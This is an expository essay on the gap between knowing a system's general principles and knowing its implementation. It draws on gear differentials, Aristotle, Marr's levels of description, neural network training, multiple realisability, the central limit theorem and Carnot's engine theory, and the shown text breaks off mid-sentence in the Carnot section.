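# Understanding a System's General Principles Without Understanding Its Implementation

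## What does it mean to know a system's principles but not its implementation?

A general principle is a relation that holds across a class of systems and that people can state without the details that differ between them. A system's implementation is the particular parts and arrangement by which it works. People often know the principle without knowing the implementation. For example, an aeronautical engineer knows why wings produce lift but may know little about the aircraft parked outside. Philosophers have discussed the gap between these two kinds of knowledge since antiquity. Researchers in artificial intelligence now face it too, because they can specify exactly how to train a neural network but mostly cannot describe the computations that the trained network performs.

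A car's differential is a small and well-understood case. It is the set of gears that connects the engine to the two driven wheels while letting them turn at different speeds, which they must do in a corner, where the outer wheel has further to travel. The engine turns a housing, the carrier. Small gears inside the carrier mesh with one gear on each wheel's shaft. On a straight road the small gears do not spin on their own axes, and both wheels turn with the carrier. In a corner they do spin, and whatever speed one wheel loses the other gains. The carrier's speed is therefore always the average of the two:

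carrier speed = (left wheel speed + right wheel speed) / 2

If the carrier turns at 400 revolutions a minute and the inner wheel at 380, the outer wheel must turn at 420. If one wheel is held still, the other turns at 800. This relation holds for gears of any material or size, as long as the two wheel-side gears match.

The equation doesn't predict when a tooth will wear away. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the differential to illustrate this limit. The gear model gives precise predictions for gears that interlock properly but doesn't cover worn teeth that slip, and anyone can see where it stops applying.

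Gear tests at NASA give an idea of how much the general principles leave out. In *The Surface Fatigue Life of Contour Induction Hardened AISI1552 Gears*, Townsend, Turza and Chaplin (1995) ran pairs of simple gears from a single batch of steel, all at the same speed and under the same load, until the teeth pitted, though one run ended without a failure. From twenty runs they estimated that a tenth of such pairs fail within 34 hours and half within 76. The pairs lasted very different times even though the same law of gearing held for all of them. These were test gears in a rig, but the same point applies to the gears in a car.

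Wear also follows general principles. *On the Correlation of Specific Film Thickness and Gear Pitting Life* pooled 258 tests and found that gears last longer as the oil film grows thicker relative to the roughness of the metal. The number of cycles by which a tenth of the gears failed ranged from 8.7 to 86.8 million. An engineer can use that trend to choose an oil, but someone still has to remove the cover to learn the condition of a particular gear tooth in a particular car.

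### Discovering a principle and applying it

The gears help to separate two questions that people often confuse. The first is whether anyone can discover the principles without examining an instance. The second is whether knowing the principles is enough to know how a given instance works.

The averaging relation follows from the geometry of meshing gears, so a draughtsman could derive it before anyone had cut a tooth. The oil-film trend was found by examining hundreds of worn gears. Neither gives the condition of a particular tooth. We can therefore derive a principle from theory without knowing how a particular system works, and a system we had to open up may still follow general principles.

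In *Prior Analytics*, Aristotle imagines a man who knows that the angles of every triangle add up to two right angles but does not know that a particular triangle exists. Aristotle says that the man knows in one sense that this triangle's angles add up to two right angles, because he knows the universal, but in another sense does not, because he lacks the knowledge proper to the particular. The *Posterior Analytics* contains a version of the same case, which Sirkel (2025), in *Aristotle on Demonstrative Knowledge*, reconstructs as a short deduction: all triangles have angles equal to two right angles; this figure in the semicircle is a triangle; therefore this figure has angles equal to two right angles. The man is missing the second premise. On Sirkel's reading, knowing the universal amounts to knowing each particular potentially, and the knowledge becomes actual when he applies it to the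 figure in front of him.

Some philosophers think this credits the man with too much knowledge. Elvidge (2023), in *How Does Aristotle Understand the Paradox of the Meno?*, agrees with the scholar Jonathan Barnes that it is unnatural to say he knows anything about a triangle he has never come across. Elvidge asks whether someone who knows that all atoms contain protons implicitly knows 10<sup>80</sup> things, one for each atom. Whether we call it knowledge matters little here, because on either view the man has to recognise the figure as a triangle before he can use the theorem.

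Even someone who recognizes an instance of a principle may still fail to apply it. In Aristotle's other example, a man knows that every mule is sterile and that the animal before him is a mule, yet believes she is pregnant because he has never considered the two facts together. Thinking harder would correct his mistake, but it would not reveal the worn tooth or the triangle's individual angles. The theorem leaves those angles open, so a person has to measure two of them to know all three. Ignorance of an instance can thus come from failing to apply the principle or from lacking a detail that the principle never covered, and only inspection supplies that detail.

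Aristotle's *Posterior Analytics* also describes the reverse, where someone knows every case but not the principle that unites them. Someone might prove the angle sum separately for equilateral, isosceles and scalene triangles. Those are all the kinds there are, but Aristotle argues that this person does not know that the result holds for triangles *as triangles*.

### Four things "understanding" may mean

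A person who claims to understand a system may mean that they can predict what it will do, explain why it does it, control it, or build one. We use one word for all these abilities because they often occur together, but a person can have some without the others.

Ptolemaic astronomers could predict the positions of the planets without a correct explanation of their motion. They did so for a thousand years by stacking circles upon circles, as The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* recounts. Newton's theory replaced the circles with a single law that also accounted for falling apples and the tides. Aristotle had already distinguished knowing a fact from knowing the reason for it. In his example, one can rightly infer that planets are near from the fact that they do not twinkle, but their not twinkling is not why they are near.

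People can understand why something happens without being able to predict its details. Chemists know what fire is and why it happens, but, as the If Anyone Builds It page observes, nobody may ever be able to look at a log and pick out the fragment that will become the first ember to float off to the west. People can also control something without being able to explain it, as they did when they lit, fed and put out fires for many thousands of years before there was any chemistry. Astronomers, by contrast, can explain why stars shine but cannot dim them.

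Building without explaining is common in modern AI, though it sounds the least likely of these combinations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the example of programs that learned through training to play Go and poker better than any person, using abilities that no human knows how to program.

The question "Do we understand this system?" is incomplete unless it specifies which aspect we mean. An engineer may be able to build a system on demand and forecast its average performance, yet be unable to explain why it gave a particular answer.

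### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed a way to sort the kinds of explanation that can be given for any machine that processes information. *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book *Vision* (Marr, 1982), describes three levels of description, each with its own choice of variables, and introduces them using the example of a supermarket cash register.

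The task level concerns what the machine computes and why. The register adds because addition fits what people expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, neither the order of the goods nor paying for them in two piles changes the total, and returning an item cancels its price. Marr notes that these conditions together define addition, so the theory of the register's task is complete without any description of digits or wiring. The algorithm level concerns how the machine represents numbers and what steps it takes. It might, for example, use decimal digits and add them from the right, carrying when a column exceeds nine. The physical level concerns what carries out the steps. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the register's transistors. W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built a machine that plays unbeatable tic-tac-toe out of Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction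 set. Philosophers use the term multiple realisability to mean that many different implementations can produce one function.

A conventional chess program, which people write line by line, fits the scheme well. Zakai (2026) works through this example on the kripken blog. The task is to pick the move most likely to win. The physical level is a processor running compiled code. The algorithm lies between the two, and many are possible. The program may look up positions in a stored list. It may also try each of its own moves, then each reply, and so on, and score the positions it reaches by rules such as three points for a knight and five for a rook.

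Looking ahead takes a lot of computation. Each half-move (one move by one player) multiplies the number of positions by about 38, so looking three full moves ahead means examining about three billion positions. Alpha-beta pruning skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice, which cuts the multiplier to about six and the total to around 47,000. With the same search depth and scoring rules, the pruned and unpruned programs find equally good moves, so an observer who saw only the moves could not tell which algorithm was running.

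The choice of algorithm can still matter a great deal to an opponent. Zakai supposes that someone has bet money on beating the program. It would help them to learn that the program looks only three moves ahead, because it would then miss a threat that takes four moves to develop. Knowing that it plays chess, or having the computer on the table, would not help. A program that relied only on stored positions would have a different weakness, since a few odd moves would lead to a position that isn't on its list.

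Marr held that the levels are only loosely coupled and that complete understanding of a machine requires all three, but he gave priority to the task level. He wrote that trying to understand perception from neurons alone is like trying to understand bird flight from feathers alone, because the structure of feathers makes sense only to someone who knows aerodynamics. This is a reason to start with the principle, but the principle will not necessarily reveal the algorithm. For example, Marr and Tomaso Poggio proposed two successive algorithms for how the brain matches the images from the two eyes. Experiments on human perception gave evidence against the first, but the theory of the task stayed the same.

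The number of levels need not be three. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, distinguished four, separating mechanisms such as adders and memories from the transistors or neurons that compose them. Poggio recalls that their earliest scheme had the organism's behaviour at the top, and that Marr insisted on replacing it with computation. The change matters because a record of what a machine does leaves out why it does it, which the shopping rules explain for the cash register.

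Marr reserved the word "implementation" for the physical level. In the broader sense, a system's implementation is the particular parts and arrangement with which it does its task, including the algorithm it runs. A chess program's search depth is therefore part of its implementation, as is its processor.

### Neural networks and what their builders choose

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its basic unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed rule to the total, such as "replace anything negative with zero". Units are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, takes in text as numbers and outputs a probability for every possible next fragment of text.

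At the start the weights are random and the outputs are useless. Training improves them by means of a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. For a language model the loss is high when the network gave a low probability to the fragment that actually came next. Gradient descent is the procedure for lowering the loss. It works out, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

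new weight = old weight − step size × (rate at which the loss changes with that weight)

A simple example of training uses a "network" with one weight, whose output is the weight times the input. The input is 2, the desired output is 6, and the weight starts at 1. The output is therefore 2, and the loss, which is the squared error, is 16. The loss changes with the weight at a rate of −16, so with a step size of 0.05 the weight rises by 0.8 to 1.8. The output becomes 3.6 and the loss drops to 5.76. Another step takes the weight to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07. More steps bring the weight closer to 3, a value that nobody entered by hand. Training a large model follows the same procedure with billions of weights and far more examples.

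Chess programs have moved from handcrafted rules to neural networks for scoring positions. Stockfish, a leading free chess engine, dropped its handcrafted scoring rules in version 16.1, released in 2024. Its search is still ordinary code that a programmer can read, but its scoring now depends on many weights, none of them labeled with a rule such as "a knight is worth three".

People choose the training recipe, which consists of the architecture (the arrangement of units and layers), the data, the objective and the learning rule. Training then sets the weights that define the trained network, and nobody chooses those one by one. Zakai writes that in chess, the builders give the network examples of what they want but do not tell it whether to memorise or calculate, or how deep to look. The architecture does little to narrow down the possible algorithms, because a large enough network can in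 principle approximate any function from inputs to outputs. Which of these algorithms training reaches is an open question.

In Marr's terms, the builders of a neural network know the task they set and the arithmetic the network runs on, but not the algorithm in between. Scholars dispute whether that amounts to not understanding networks. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was different because people wrote its code by hand. As the If Anyone Builds It page points out, one can open any part of that code and see what it does and how it relates to the rest.

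Mechanistic interpretability research tries to recover the internal parts and algorithms by which a trained network produces its outputs. Its practitioners have better access to their subject than almost any other scientists. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that they can read every weight exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and alter the network at any point while it runs. They compare this to a physicist who could see and move every atom at will. But the meaningful variables, which researchers call features, are generally not single units or weights. Researchers have to guess at them and then test the guess, for example by changing an internal value and checking whether the output changes as expected.

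Such an account can match all of the network's outputs and still be wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require what they call explanatory faithfulness, which means that the explanation's intermediate steps must match the network's intermediate states. For example, a description of the unpruned chess search would account for every move the pruned program makes, but it would misdescribe how that program chooses its moves.

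A network's success at its task is also poor evidence that it has found the principle a scientist would look for. The Transmitter describes an experiment by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, who used Newton's laws to generate tens of millions of artificial orbits and then trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to continue them. It predicted the planets' positions very accurately. But when the researchers trained it further to output the gravitational forces behind the motion, the results implied a nonsensical law of gravity that changed with the sample of data. The network had apparently learned a patchwork of shortcuts that worked for the solar systems it had seen. The force outputs were enough to show that it had no single law, but identifying the shortcuts would require examining its internal computations.

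## Why can an explanation leave out the details?

We can state the averaging law for a car's differential without mentioning steel, and Marr could say what a cash register computes without describing its wiring. People who use such principles ignore most of the facts about the machine and still get the right answer. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about why this works and whether people who ignore those facts explain less than they could.

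### The peg and the board

Hilary Putnam (1975), in *Philosophy and Our Mental Life*, imagined a board with two holes, a round one an inch across and a square one with one-inch sides. A rigid cubical peg, fifteen-sixteenths of an inch on each side, fits through the square hole but not the round one. Geometry explains why. The peg's face is slightly narrower than the square hole, but it measures about 1.33 inches from corner to corner, which is too wide for the round hole.

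Someone could in principle list every particle in the peg and the board and deduce the same result from the laws of physics. Putnam thought this deduction was either no explanation or a terrible one, because it hides the sizes and the rigidity among many facts that make no difference. He also thought the geometrical explanation was better because it is more general. It covers pegs of wood or steel, and would even cover a peg made of a continuous material without molecules.

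Putnam had already used the peg example in 1973, and objections soon followed. Lugg, in *Putnam on reductionism*, pointed out that one could accept the particle deduction as an explanation but deny that it is a *revealing* one. Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, made a similar objection. Someone who says the peg fits the square hole because it is green is mistaken, since the colour has no effect on where the peg goes. The particles do have an effect, so someone who describes them has still explained the result, even if they have told us more than we wanted to hear. Sober concludes that the choice between a broad explanation and a deep one is a matter of taste.

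In *Special Sciences* (1974), Jerry Fodor argued that physics cannot replace an economic law such as Gresham's law. According to that law, when two kinds of money have the same face value, people spend the less valuable kind and hoard the other. People can pay with banknotes, strings of shells or a signed cheque, which have nothing interesting in common physically. A physicist could describe each payment, but the physical equivalent of "payment" would be an enormous list joined by "or". Fodor held that such a list does not pick out a natural kind and therefore cannot appear in a law.

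This is an argument from multiple realisability, which philosophers of mind made famous. In the examples from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability*, pain might correspond to one type of physical state in a human and another in a Martian or a robot. Many philosophers concluded that pain cannot be identical to any one type of physical state.

Unlike Fodor, Sober accepts laws that join different cases with "or". The law that water boils above 100°C also covers a list of cases (101°C, 102°C and so on), and nobody objects to it. If we knew the physical law for each kind of payment and knew that the list was complete, we could deduce the economist's law. Sober thinks the economist's law would then seem less mysterious.

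His best example is smoking. Suppose that cigarette smoke always contains one of two carcinogens. The risk of cancer for smokers as a group is then a weighted average:

risk from smoking = (share inhaling A × risk from A) + (share inhaling B × risk from B)

Suppose substance A carries a risk of 10% and substance B a risk of 30%. If half of all smokers inhale A and the other half inhale B, the average risk from smoking is 20%. If manufacturers change their tobacco so that 80% of smokers inhale A, the average falls to 14%, even though people smoke as much as before. Smoking is multiply realisable here, but a doctor who knows only that a patient smokes can't tell whether that patient's risk is 10% or 30%. So multiple realisability alone doesn't justify leaving out the details. We also need to know that the different realisers lead to the same outcome.

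### Conditional irrelevance

Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, turns this requirement into a definition. It relies on the idea of an intervention, which is roughly a change that an experimenter makes to one variable in order to see what follows. Let E be the outcome we want to explain, X a small set of higher-level variables, and Y a much larger set of lower-level ones. Y is conditionally irrelevant to E, given X, if:

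1. some intervention on X changes E;
2. some intervention on Y changes E;
3. once an intervention has fixed X, no further change to Y that is compatible with that value of X changes E.

In symbols, the third condition is that E(x, y₁) = E(x, y₂) for every x and all y₁ and y₂ compatible with x.

The peg passes this test. Let E be which holes the peg goes through, X the dimensions and rigidity of the peg and board, and Y the arrangement of their atoms. If we cut the peg down to 0.7 inches, it measures 0.99 inches corner to corner, which is narrow enough to pass through both holes, so X matters. Y matters too, because we cut the peg down by removing atoms. But if we replace oak with steel and keep the dimensions and rigidity the same, the peg goes through the same holes.

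Smoking fails the test because two people who smoke the same amount can have different risks. Woodward notes that multiple realisability requires only that *some* different arrangements produce the same higher-level value. Conditional irrelevance is much stronger because it requires *all* the arrangements compatible with that value to lead to the same outcome.

The second condition also deals with Sober's green peg. The peg's colour is irrelevant whatever else we know, while its atoms are irrelevant only once we know its size and rigidity. Sober is right that these are different kinds of irrelevance, but an explanation can leave out details of either kind.

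Whether a detail is irrelevant depends on the question. The peg's material matters if we ask whether it floats, because oak floats and steel sinks even when the dimensions and rigidity are the same. Woodward, in *Downward Causation and Levels*, gives the example of a gas. A full description needs six numbers for each molecule, more than 10<sup>24</sup> in all, but temperature and volume are enough to determine the pressure, except for a set of molecular arrangements with a total probability of zero. The same variables do not determine how much heat it takes to warm the gas by a degree. Physicists need quantum mechanics for that. Woodward adds that we cannot work out by reasoning alone which details we may neglect and have to check each new question empirically.

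Woodward makes a weaker claim for the higher-level explanation than Putnam did. He thinks the explanation in terms of size and rigidity would be no worse than the particle calculation even if we could carry that calculation out, but he does not argue that it would be better. His critics reply that fundamental physics must always answer more questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Woodward answers that we have to produce an explanation, not just know that one must exist. For example, Richard Feynman said in the mid-1950s that he did not understand superconductivity, although he had helped create the fundamental theory of how electrons behave. The Nobel Prize for explaining superconductivity went to the people who worked out what it depends on.

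Haug argues in *Abstraction, Multiple Realizability, and the Explanatory Value of Omitting Irrelevant Details* that we could leave out the details even if a property had only one possible physical realiser, so that there was nothing to vary in the third condition. A description of the peg's atoms has to specify what they are, how they bond and at what angles, and none of this appears in the geometrical explanation. Haug also points out that people can discover and confirm the rule about pegs and holes without knowing anything about atoms, as carpenters did long before atomic physics.

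### Coins and dice

In probability theory, we can see exactly how conditional irrelevance arises. We could toss a fair coin 100 times and count the heads, then roll a die 100 times and add up the numbers. The two totals have almost the same probability distribution once we rescale them, even though a coin has two outcomes and a die has six.

If a head scores 1 and a tail scores 0, the mean is 0.5 and every toss lands 0.5 away from it, so the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.25. Variances of independent results add up, so the total of a hundred tosses has a mean of 50 and a variance of 25. Its standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is 5. A die roll has a mean of 3.5 and a variance of about 2.92, so the total of a hundred rolls has a mean of 350 and a standard deviation of about 17.1. Subtracting its mean from each total and dividing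 by its standard deviation puts the two totals on the same scale.

| | 100 coins | 100 dice |
|---|---|---|
| Mean total | 50 | 350 |
| Standard deviation | 5 | 17.1 |
| 1.9 standard deviations above the mean | 59.5 | 382.5 |
| Chance of a higher total | 2.8% | 2.8% |

The bell-shaped normal curve gives 2.9%. The central limit theorem guarantees this agreement for independent results that all come from the same distribution, provided that the distribution has a finite variance. As we add more results, the distribution of their rescaled total approaches the normal curve, whatever the shape of the original distribution.

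The details disappear because the features that distinguish one distribution from another grow more slowly than the factors we divide them by when rescaling. Statisticians describe the shape of a coin's or a die's distribution with numbers called cumulants. The first is the mean and the second is the variance. The third measures how lopsided the distribution is, and the fourth how heavy its tails are compared with a normal curve. When we add *n* independent results, every cumulant becomes *n* times as large. But rescaling divides the third cumulant by the cube of the standard deviation, which grows as *n*<sup>3/2</sup>, and the fourth by the fourth power of the standard deviation, which grows as *n*<sup>2</sup>. Lopsidedness therefore shrinks as 1/√*n* and the difference in the tails as 1/*n*. The higher cumulants vanish even faster. This leaves only the mean and the variance, which we have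 already used in the rescaling.

The number of results we must add before their total roughly follows a normal curve depends on the details. A single toss of a biased coin that lands heads 10% of the time has a skewness (the standard measure of lopsidedness) of 2.67. The total number of heads has a skewness of 0.27 after 100 tosses and 0.027 after 10,000. The details also affect the far tails. The number of heads in 100 fair coin tosses can never be more than 10 standard deviations above the mean, whereas the total of 100 dice can reach 14.6, and the normal curve has no upper limit. These differences matter to an insurer worried about extreme losses.

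The theorem fails if the variance is infinite. For example, suppose a person stands one metre from an endless straight wall and repeatedly spins a pointer. Each time it stops facing the wall, they mark the spot it points at. Most marks are close by, but when the pointer is almost parallel to the wall, the mark is extremely far away. About 6.3% of the marks land more than ten metres from the point on the wall nearest the person. The average position of 100 marks has the same chance of being more than ten metres from that point, and so does the average of a million. With a finite variance, averaging 100 results would make the spread ten times narrower. Here averaging doesn't narrow the spread at all, because a single huge value can outweigh all the others.

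Even then, the details may not matter, since sums of such wild variables often approach other standard curves. But assuming the normal curve would be badly wrong. It would also be wrong for coins that were not independent. A hundred coins glued into a single sheet, all facing the same way, give either 0 or 100 heads.

So we cannot use the theorem without knowing something about how the measurements arise, and we may not be able to learn this from the data. Any finite list of measurements has a finite variance, even a list of marks on the endless wall. If the wall stops ten metres away on either side, the underlying variance is also finite and the theorem applies. We therefore need to know whether the wall ends, but not everything else about the pointer and the wall.

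### Minimal models

Physicists have found that many small-scale details of matter likewise have little effect on its large-scale behaviour. They can simulate a flowing liquid with a crude computer model in which particles move across a triangular grid, one step at a time, in one of six directions. Particles that meet head-on leave in another pair of opposite directions. The rules conserve the number of particles and their total momentum. Although real liquids aren't made of particles on a grid, if we average over enough particles in the model, the flow along a channel is fastest in the middle and falls off towards the walls, as it does in real liquids.

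The physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff, whom Woodward quotes, were delighted but not surprised that large-scale behaviour does not depend on every microscopic detail. If it did, they wrote, we would need to model quarks to model a bulldozer, and physics could not exist. They called this imaginary situation "model chaos".

*Minimal Model Explanations* (Robert Batterman and Collin Rice, 2014) asks how such an unrealistic model can explain anything. It argues that an explanation has to do more than list the important features that the grid and the liquid share, such as the conservation of momentum. It also has to show why everything else is irrelevant.

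Physicists use renormalisation to show why an explanation can leave out details. They can model a magnet as a grid of tiny arrows that point up or down, where neighbouring arrows tend to line up. They divide the grid into blocks of nine and replace each block with a single arrow that points the way most of the nine did. Then they work out what forces between the new arrows would give the same large-scale behaviour, and repeat the process. Each round describes the magnet at a larger scale. Some differences between materials shrink from round to round, so they cannot affect the large-scale behaviour. Only the differences that grow matter. Materials that end up with the same description belong to the same universality class.

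The coins and dice are a simple case of this. Adding the results in pairs and dividing each sum by √2 keeps the variance the same. Repeating this makes the distribution approach the normal curve. Each round reduces the lopsidedness by a factor of √2 and halves the difference in the tails.

Renormalisation explains some surprising similarities between different materials. As a liquid and its vapour approach the critical temperature, at which they become indistinguishable, the difference between their densities shrinks as roughly the 0.33 power of the remaining temperature gap, so reducing the gap to an eighth halves the difference. The strength of certain magnets fades with the same power as they approach the temperature at which they lose their magnetism. But the critical temperature itself differs between substances. It is 374°C for water and 31°C for carbon dioxide, and an engineer who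 needs it has to measure it or calculate it from the properties of the particular molecules.

Marc Lange (2015) raised two objections in a reply to Batterman and Rice. First, he argued that if the grid explains the liquid because both belong to the same universality class, then the liquid should equally explain the grid, yet nobody would explain a computer program's behaviour by citing a liquid. Second, he argued that belonging to the same universality class is itself a shared feature, so Batterman and Rice have not replaced the account they criticised.

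Both objections seem fair. They show that the grid model doesn't explain why liquids flow as they do. The shared features, together with the argument that nothing else matters, explain it, and the grid is just a convenient member of the class to calculate with. This doesn't weaken the case for leaving out the details, because Lange does not dispute that they are irrelevant. The argument from renormalisation gives us a reason to expect a new liquid to behave like the ones we have tested, as long as we have correctly placed it in the class.

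### Jade, and whether more detail is better

Jaegwon Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, argued that multiple realisability should make us trust higher-level laws less. His example was jade, which is two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose a geologist measures the density of a thousand pieces of jade, all jadeite, and concludes that jade is about 3.3 times as dense as water. Nephrite is closer to 3.0 times as dense. The samples were no evidence about nephrite, so "jade" is a poor term to use in a law. Kim argued that if pain is one physical state in humans and a very different one in octopuses, then "pain" is like "jade". Psychology would split into a separate science for each kind of physical structure, each reducible to the physical science of that structure.

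Fodor replied in 1997 that jade is a bad kind only because its two minerals behave differently. We have to find out whether pains behave differently in different creatures, since this doesn't follow from a difference in their physical bases. But Fodor admitted that he had no idea why such different mechanisms so often produce the same stable patterns.

In some cases, the central limit theorem and renormalisation explain why the details don't matter. Someone who had studied only coins could safely predict the curve for 100 dice, because the theorem covers both. Nobody has a comparable theorem about pain, so Kim's warning is sensible. Evidence from one kind of system supports claims about another only if we have a reason to think their differences don't matter, or have tested enough of both to see that they don't.

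Kim's side can also point out that a long list of physical descriptions joined by "or" would cover exactly the same cases as the higher-level term. Haug grants that such a list could be as general as the term, but it would still include many bonds and angles that play no part in why the peg gets stuck.

Other philosophers defend detail. In *Are More Details Better?*, Carl Craver and David Kaplan (2020) argue that more *relevant* details about the mechanism that produces a phenomenon make a better explanation. They reject the common charge that anyone who thinks we explain phenomena by describing mechanisms must want every fact about the mechanism. Which details are relevant depends on the contrast we want to explain. For example, the parts of the mechanism that explain why a neuron fires at all differ from those that explain why it fires in bursts.

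Woodward agrees that we should add any detail that still makes a difference once the higher-level variables are fixed. He expects this to be common in psychology, where facts about the brain probably matter even when we know everything about a person's beliefs and moods. In those cases he would prefer an explanation that combines variables from both levels. The remaining dispute is mostly about which details matter in a particular case, and we can settle that by experiment. In the smoking example, researchers would compare people who smoke the same amount but inhale different carcinogens.

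We may also want the details to answer a different question. Ned Block's *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back* gives an example from computing. If a program contains a mistake, an explanation in terms of the program covers every computer that runs it, whatever the hardware. But a computer may also go wrong because something shakes it, and nobody could find that cause by reading the program. An explanation in terms of hardware would also be general, because it would cover other machines built from the same parts, including ones that run completely different programs.

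### Sullivan on black boxes

Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, applies this way of thinking to scientific models. She argues that a neural network can help us understand a phenomenon even if we don't understand the network itself, which many researchers doubt. She thinks the usual obstacle to understanding is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon it is supposed to represent.

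She starts with a program that calculates factorials, such as 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 5,040. The program can keep a running product, or it can set up the chain of multiplications first and then work back through it. A climate scientist whose model uses factorials does not need to know which method it uses. A programmer who wanted to stop the calculation halfway and see how far it had got would need to know, since only the running product allows that.

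The same is true of whole models, such as Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of coin sit on a checkerboard, and a coin moves to the nearest free square if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are its own kind. After enough moves the board is segregated, although no coin required a majority of its own kind. This happens whether someone runs the model on a computer or by hand, and whatever order the coins move in. The model shows how mild preferences *could* segregate a city. Showing that they actually do requires evidence about why real people move house. Researchers had none when Schelling published the model in 1971, and got some limited evidence about twenty years later.

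Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque:

- **Melanoma.** This network classifies photographs of moles. Doctors already have extensive evidence that the look of a mole is connected to cancer, so the link is strong, and she thinks the network can help explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy.
- **Deep Patient.** Researchers trained this network on the records of about 700,000 patients and used it to predict 78 medical problems, from schizophrenia to severe diabetes. It did unexpectedly badly on uncomplicated diabetes. The researchers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the fact that a patient had been tested said little about their risk. That suggests that the network was partly tracking doctors' decisions instead of the causes of disease, and the link is correspondingly weaker.
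- **Sexual orientation.** This network looked at five dating-site photographs of each person. Given one gay and one straight man, it picked out the gay man 91% of the time, and it scored 83% for women. Its makers offered this as support for a theory about hormones in the womb. But the network also picked up on grooming and on how people pose for such photographs, neither of which has anything to do with the womb. Here the link is so weak that Sullivan thinks the network tells us nothing about the origins of sexual orientation.

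Since the three networks are equally opaque but teach us different amounts, she concludes that opacity does not explain the difference. She adds that we would learn very little from a model if we knew only its inputs and outputs, and nothing about how it worked or what it calculated. Neural networks are less opaque than that, because researchers know how they trained them and can test roughly which parts of an image affect the answer.

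Beisbart is less optimistic in *Digging deeper with deep learning*, arguing that to understand why something happens, a person needs an explanation that they can accept, justify and reason with. Researchers have trained networks that forecast the weather almost as well as a leading conventional model, with almost no meteorology built in. The networks' weights may contain an explanation of tomorrow's storm, but the forecasters typically do not know whether they do, so they cannot use it. Beisbart allows that scientists can still learn a great deal by using a network as one tool in a longer investigation.

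Sullivan's comparison does show that a strong link matters and that some kinds of ignorance are harmless. Her analogy with Schelling's model is weaker. We don't know the programming language or the order of the moves in his model, but we can check that neither affects the result. We do know the 30% rule, which is the part that is supposed to match the world. With the melanoma network, we don't know which features of a mole produce the diagnosis, and a doctor would need to know that to compare the network's reasons with medical evidence. We can predict some of the network's weaknesses without inspecting its weights. Its makers trained it mostly on pictures of white skin, for example, so we can expect it to be unreliable on darker skin. But to learn whether it responds to the edge of a mole or to a ruler lying beside it, someone has to test that network itself.

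## How much did engineers understand before their machines worked?

The melanoma network is a working device that its users can't fully explain, and engineers have been building such devices for centuries. Steam engines had pumped water out of British mines for over a hundred years before the French engineer Sadi Carnot, in *Reflections on the Motive Power of Heat* (1824), set out a theory that covered all of them. He complained that people were still trying to improve the engines "almost by chance".

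### Carnot's limit

Carnot wanted to know whether improvements to engines had a limit, and whether air, alcohol vapour or some other substance would work better than steam. He thought he could answer these questions only by ignoring the mechanism of any particular engine. In every engine, heat passes from something hot, the furnace, to something cold, such as the condenser in which steam turns back into water. Like many of his contemporaries, he took heat to be a fluid called caloric, which engines neither create nor destroy. On this view, caloric drives an engine by falling from a higher temperature to a lower one, as falling water turns a waterwheel without being used up.

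His argument, with some numbers added, runs as follows:

1. Imagine an ideal engine consisting of gas in a cylinder with a piston. The gas expands while touching the furnace, then expands further on its own until it has cooled to the temperature of the condenser. The piston compresses it while it touches the condenser, and then compresses it on its own until it is as hot as the furnace again. Hot gas pushes harder than cold gas, so the expansion yields more work than the compression uses up.
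2. Bodies at different temperatures never touch in this engine, so it can also run backwards. It then uses up the same amount of work and carries the same amount of heat from the condenser to the furnace.
3. Suppose someone invents a better engine, which gets 120 units of work from an amount of heat that gives the ideal engine only 100. We could spend 100 of those units on running the ideal engine backwards. All the heat would then be back in the furnace, and we would have 20 units of work left over.
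4. By repeating this we could get unlimited work from nothing. That is impossible, so nobody can build the better engine.

It follows that every ideal engine working between the same two temperatures gets the same maximum work from the same heat, whatever substance it contains. Carnot checked this against the measurements he had. For a fall of one degree at about 78°C, he calculated 1.230 units of work for alcohol vapour and 1.212 for steam. He concluded that alcohol engines would not give the extra power people expected.

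Carnot also warned that the theory of heat he was relying on did not look entirely solid, and he was right. In the 1840s Julius Mayer and James Joule established that energy is conserved, which means that an engine uses up some of its heat in doing work. De Oliveira (2025), in *Reflections of Sadi Carnot*, describes how, from 1850 onwards, the German physicist Rudolf Clausius dropped the claim that an engine gives out as much heat as it takes in but kept Carnot's principle that the work it can get from each unit of heat depends only on the two temperatures.

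The last step of the argument then needed repair. Suppose the ideal engine takes in 300 units of heat, turns 100 into work and passes 200 to the condenser. The better engine also takes in 300, but turns 120 into work and passes on 180. If we use 100 units of its work to run the ideal engine backwards, the furnace gets its 300 units back, but the condenser gives up 200 after receiving only 180. The 20 units of spare work come from the condenser's heat, so no energy has been created. Clausius needed a new premise, that heat never passes from a cold body to a hot one unless something else changes too. The better engine would break this rule, since we could use the spare work to heat the furnace by friction.

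Energy conservation gives the work as the difference between the heat taken in and the heat passed on. De Oliveira shows that the ratio of these two amounts of heat depends only on the temperatures, and that the ratios multiply when one engine's waste heat drives a second engine. Physicists can therefore choose a temperature scale on which the ratio of the heats equals the ratio of the temperatures. If T<sub>h</sub> is the temperature of the furnace and T<sub>c</sub> that of the condenser, both measured from absolute zero in kelvins, then

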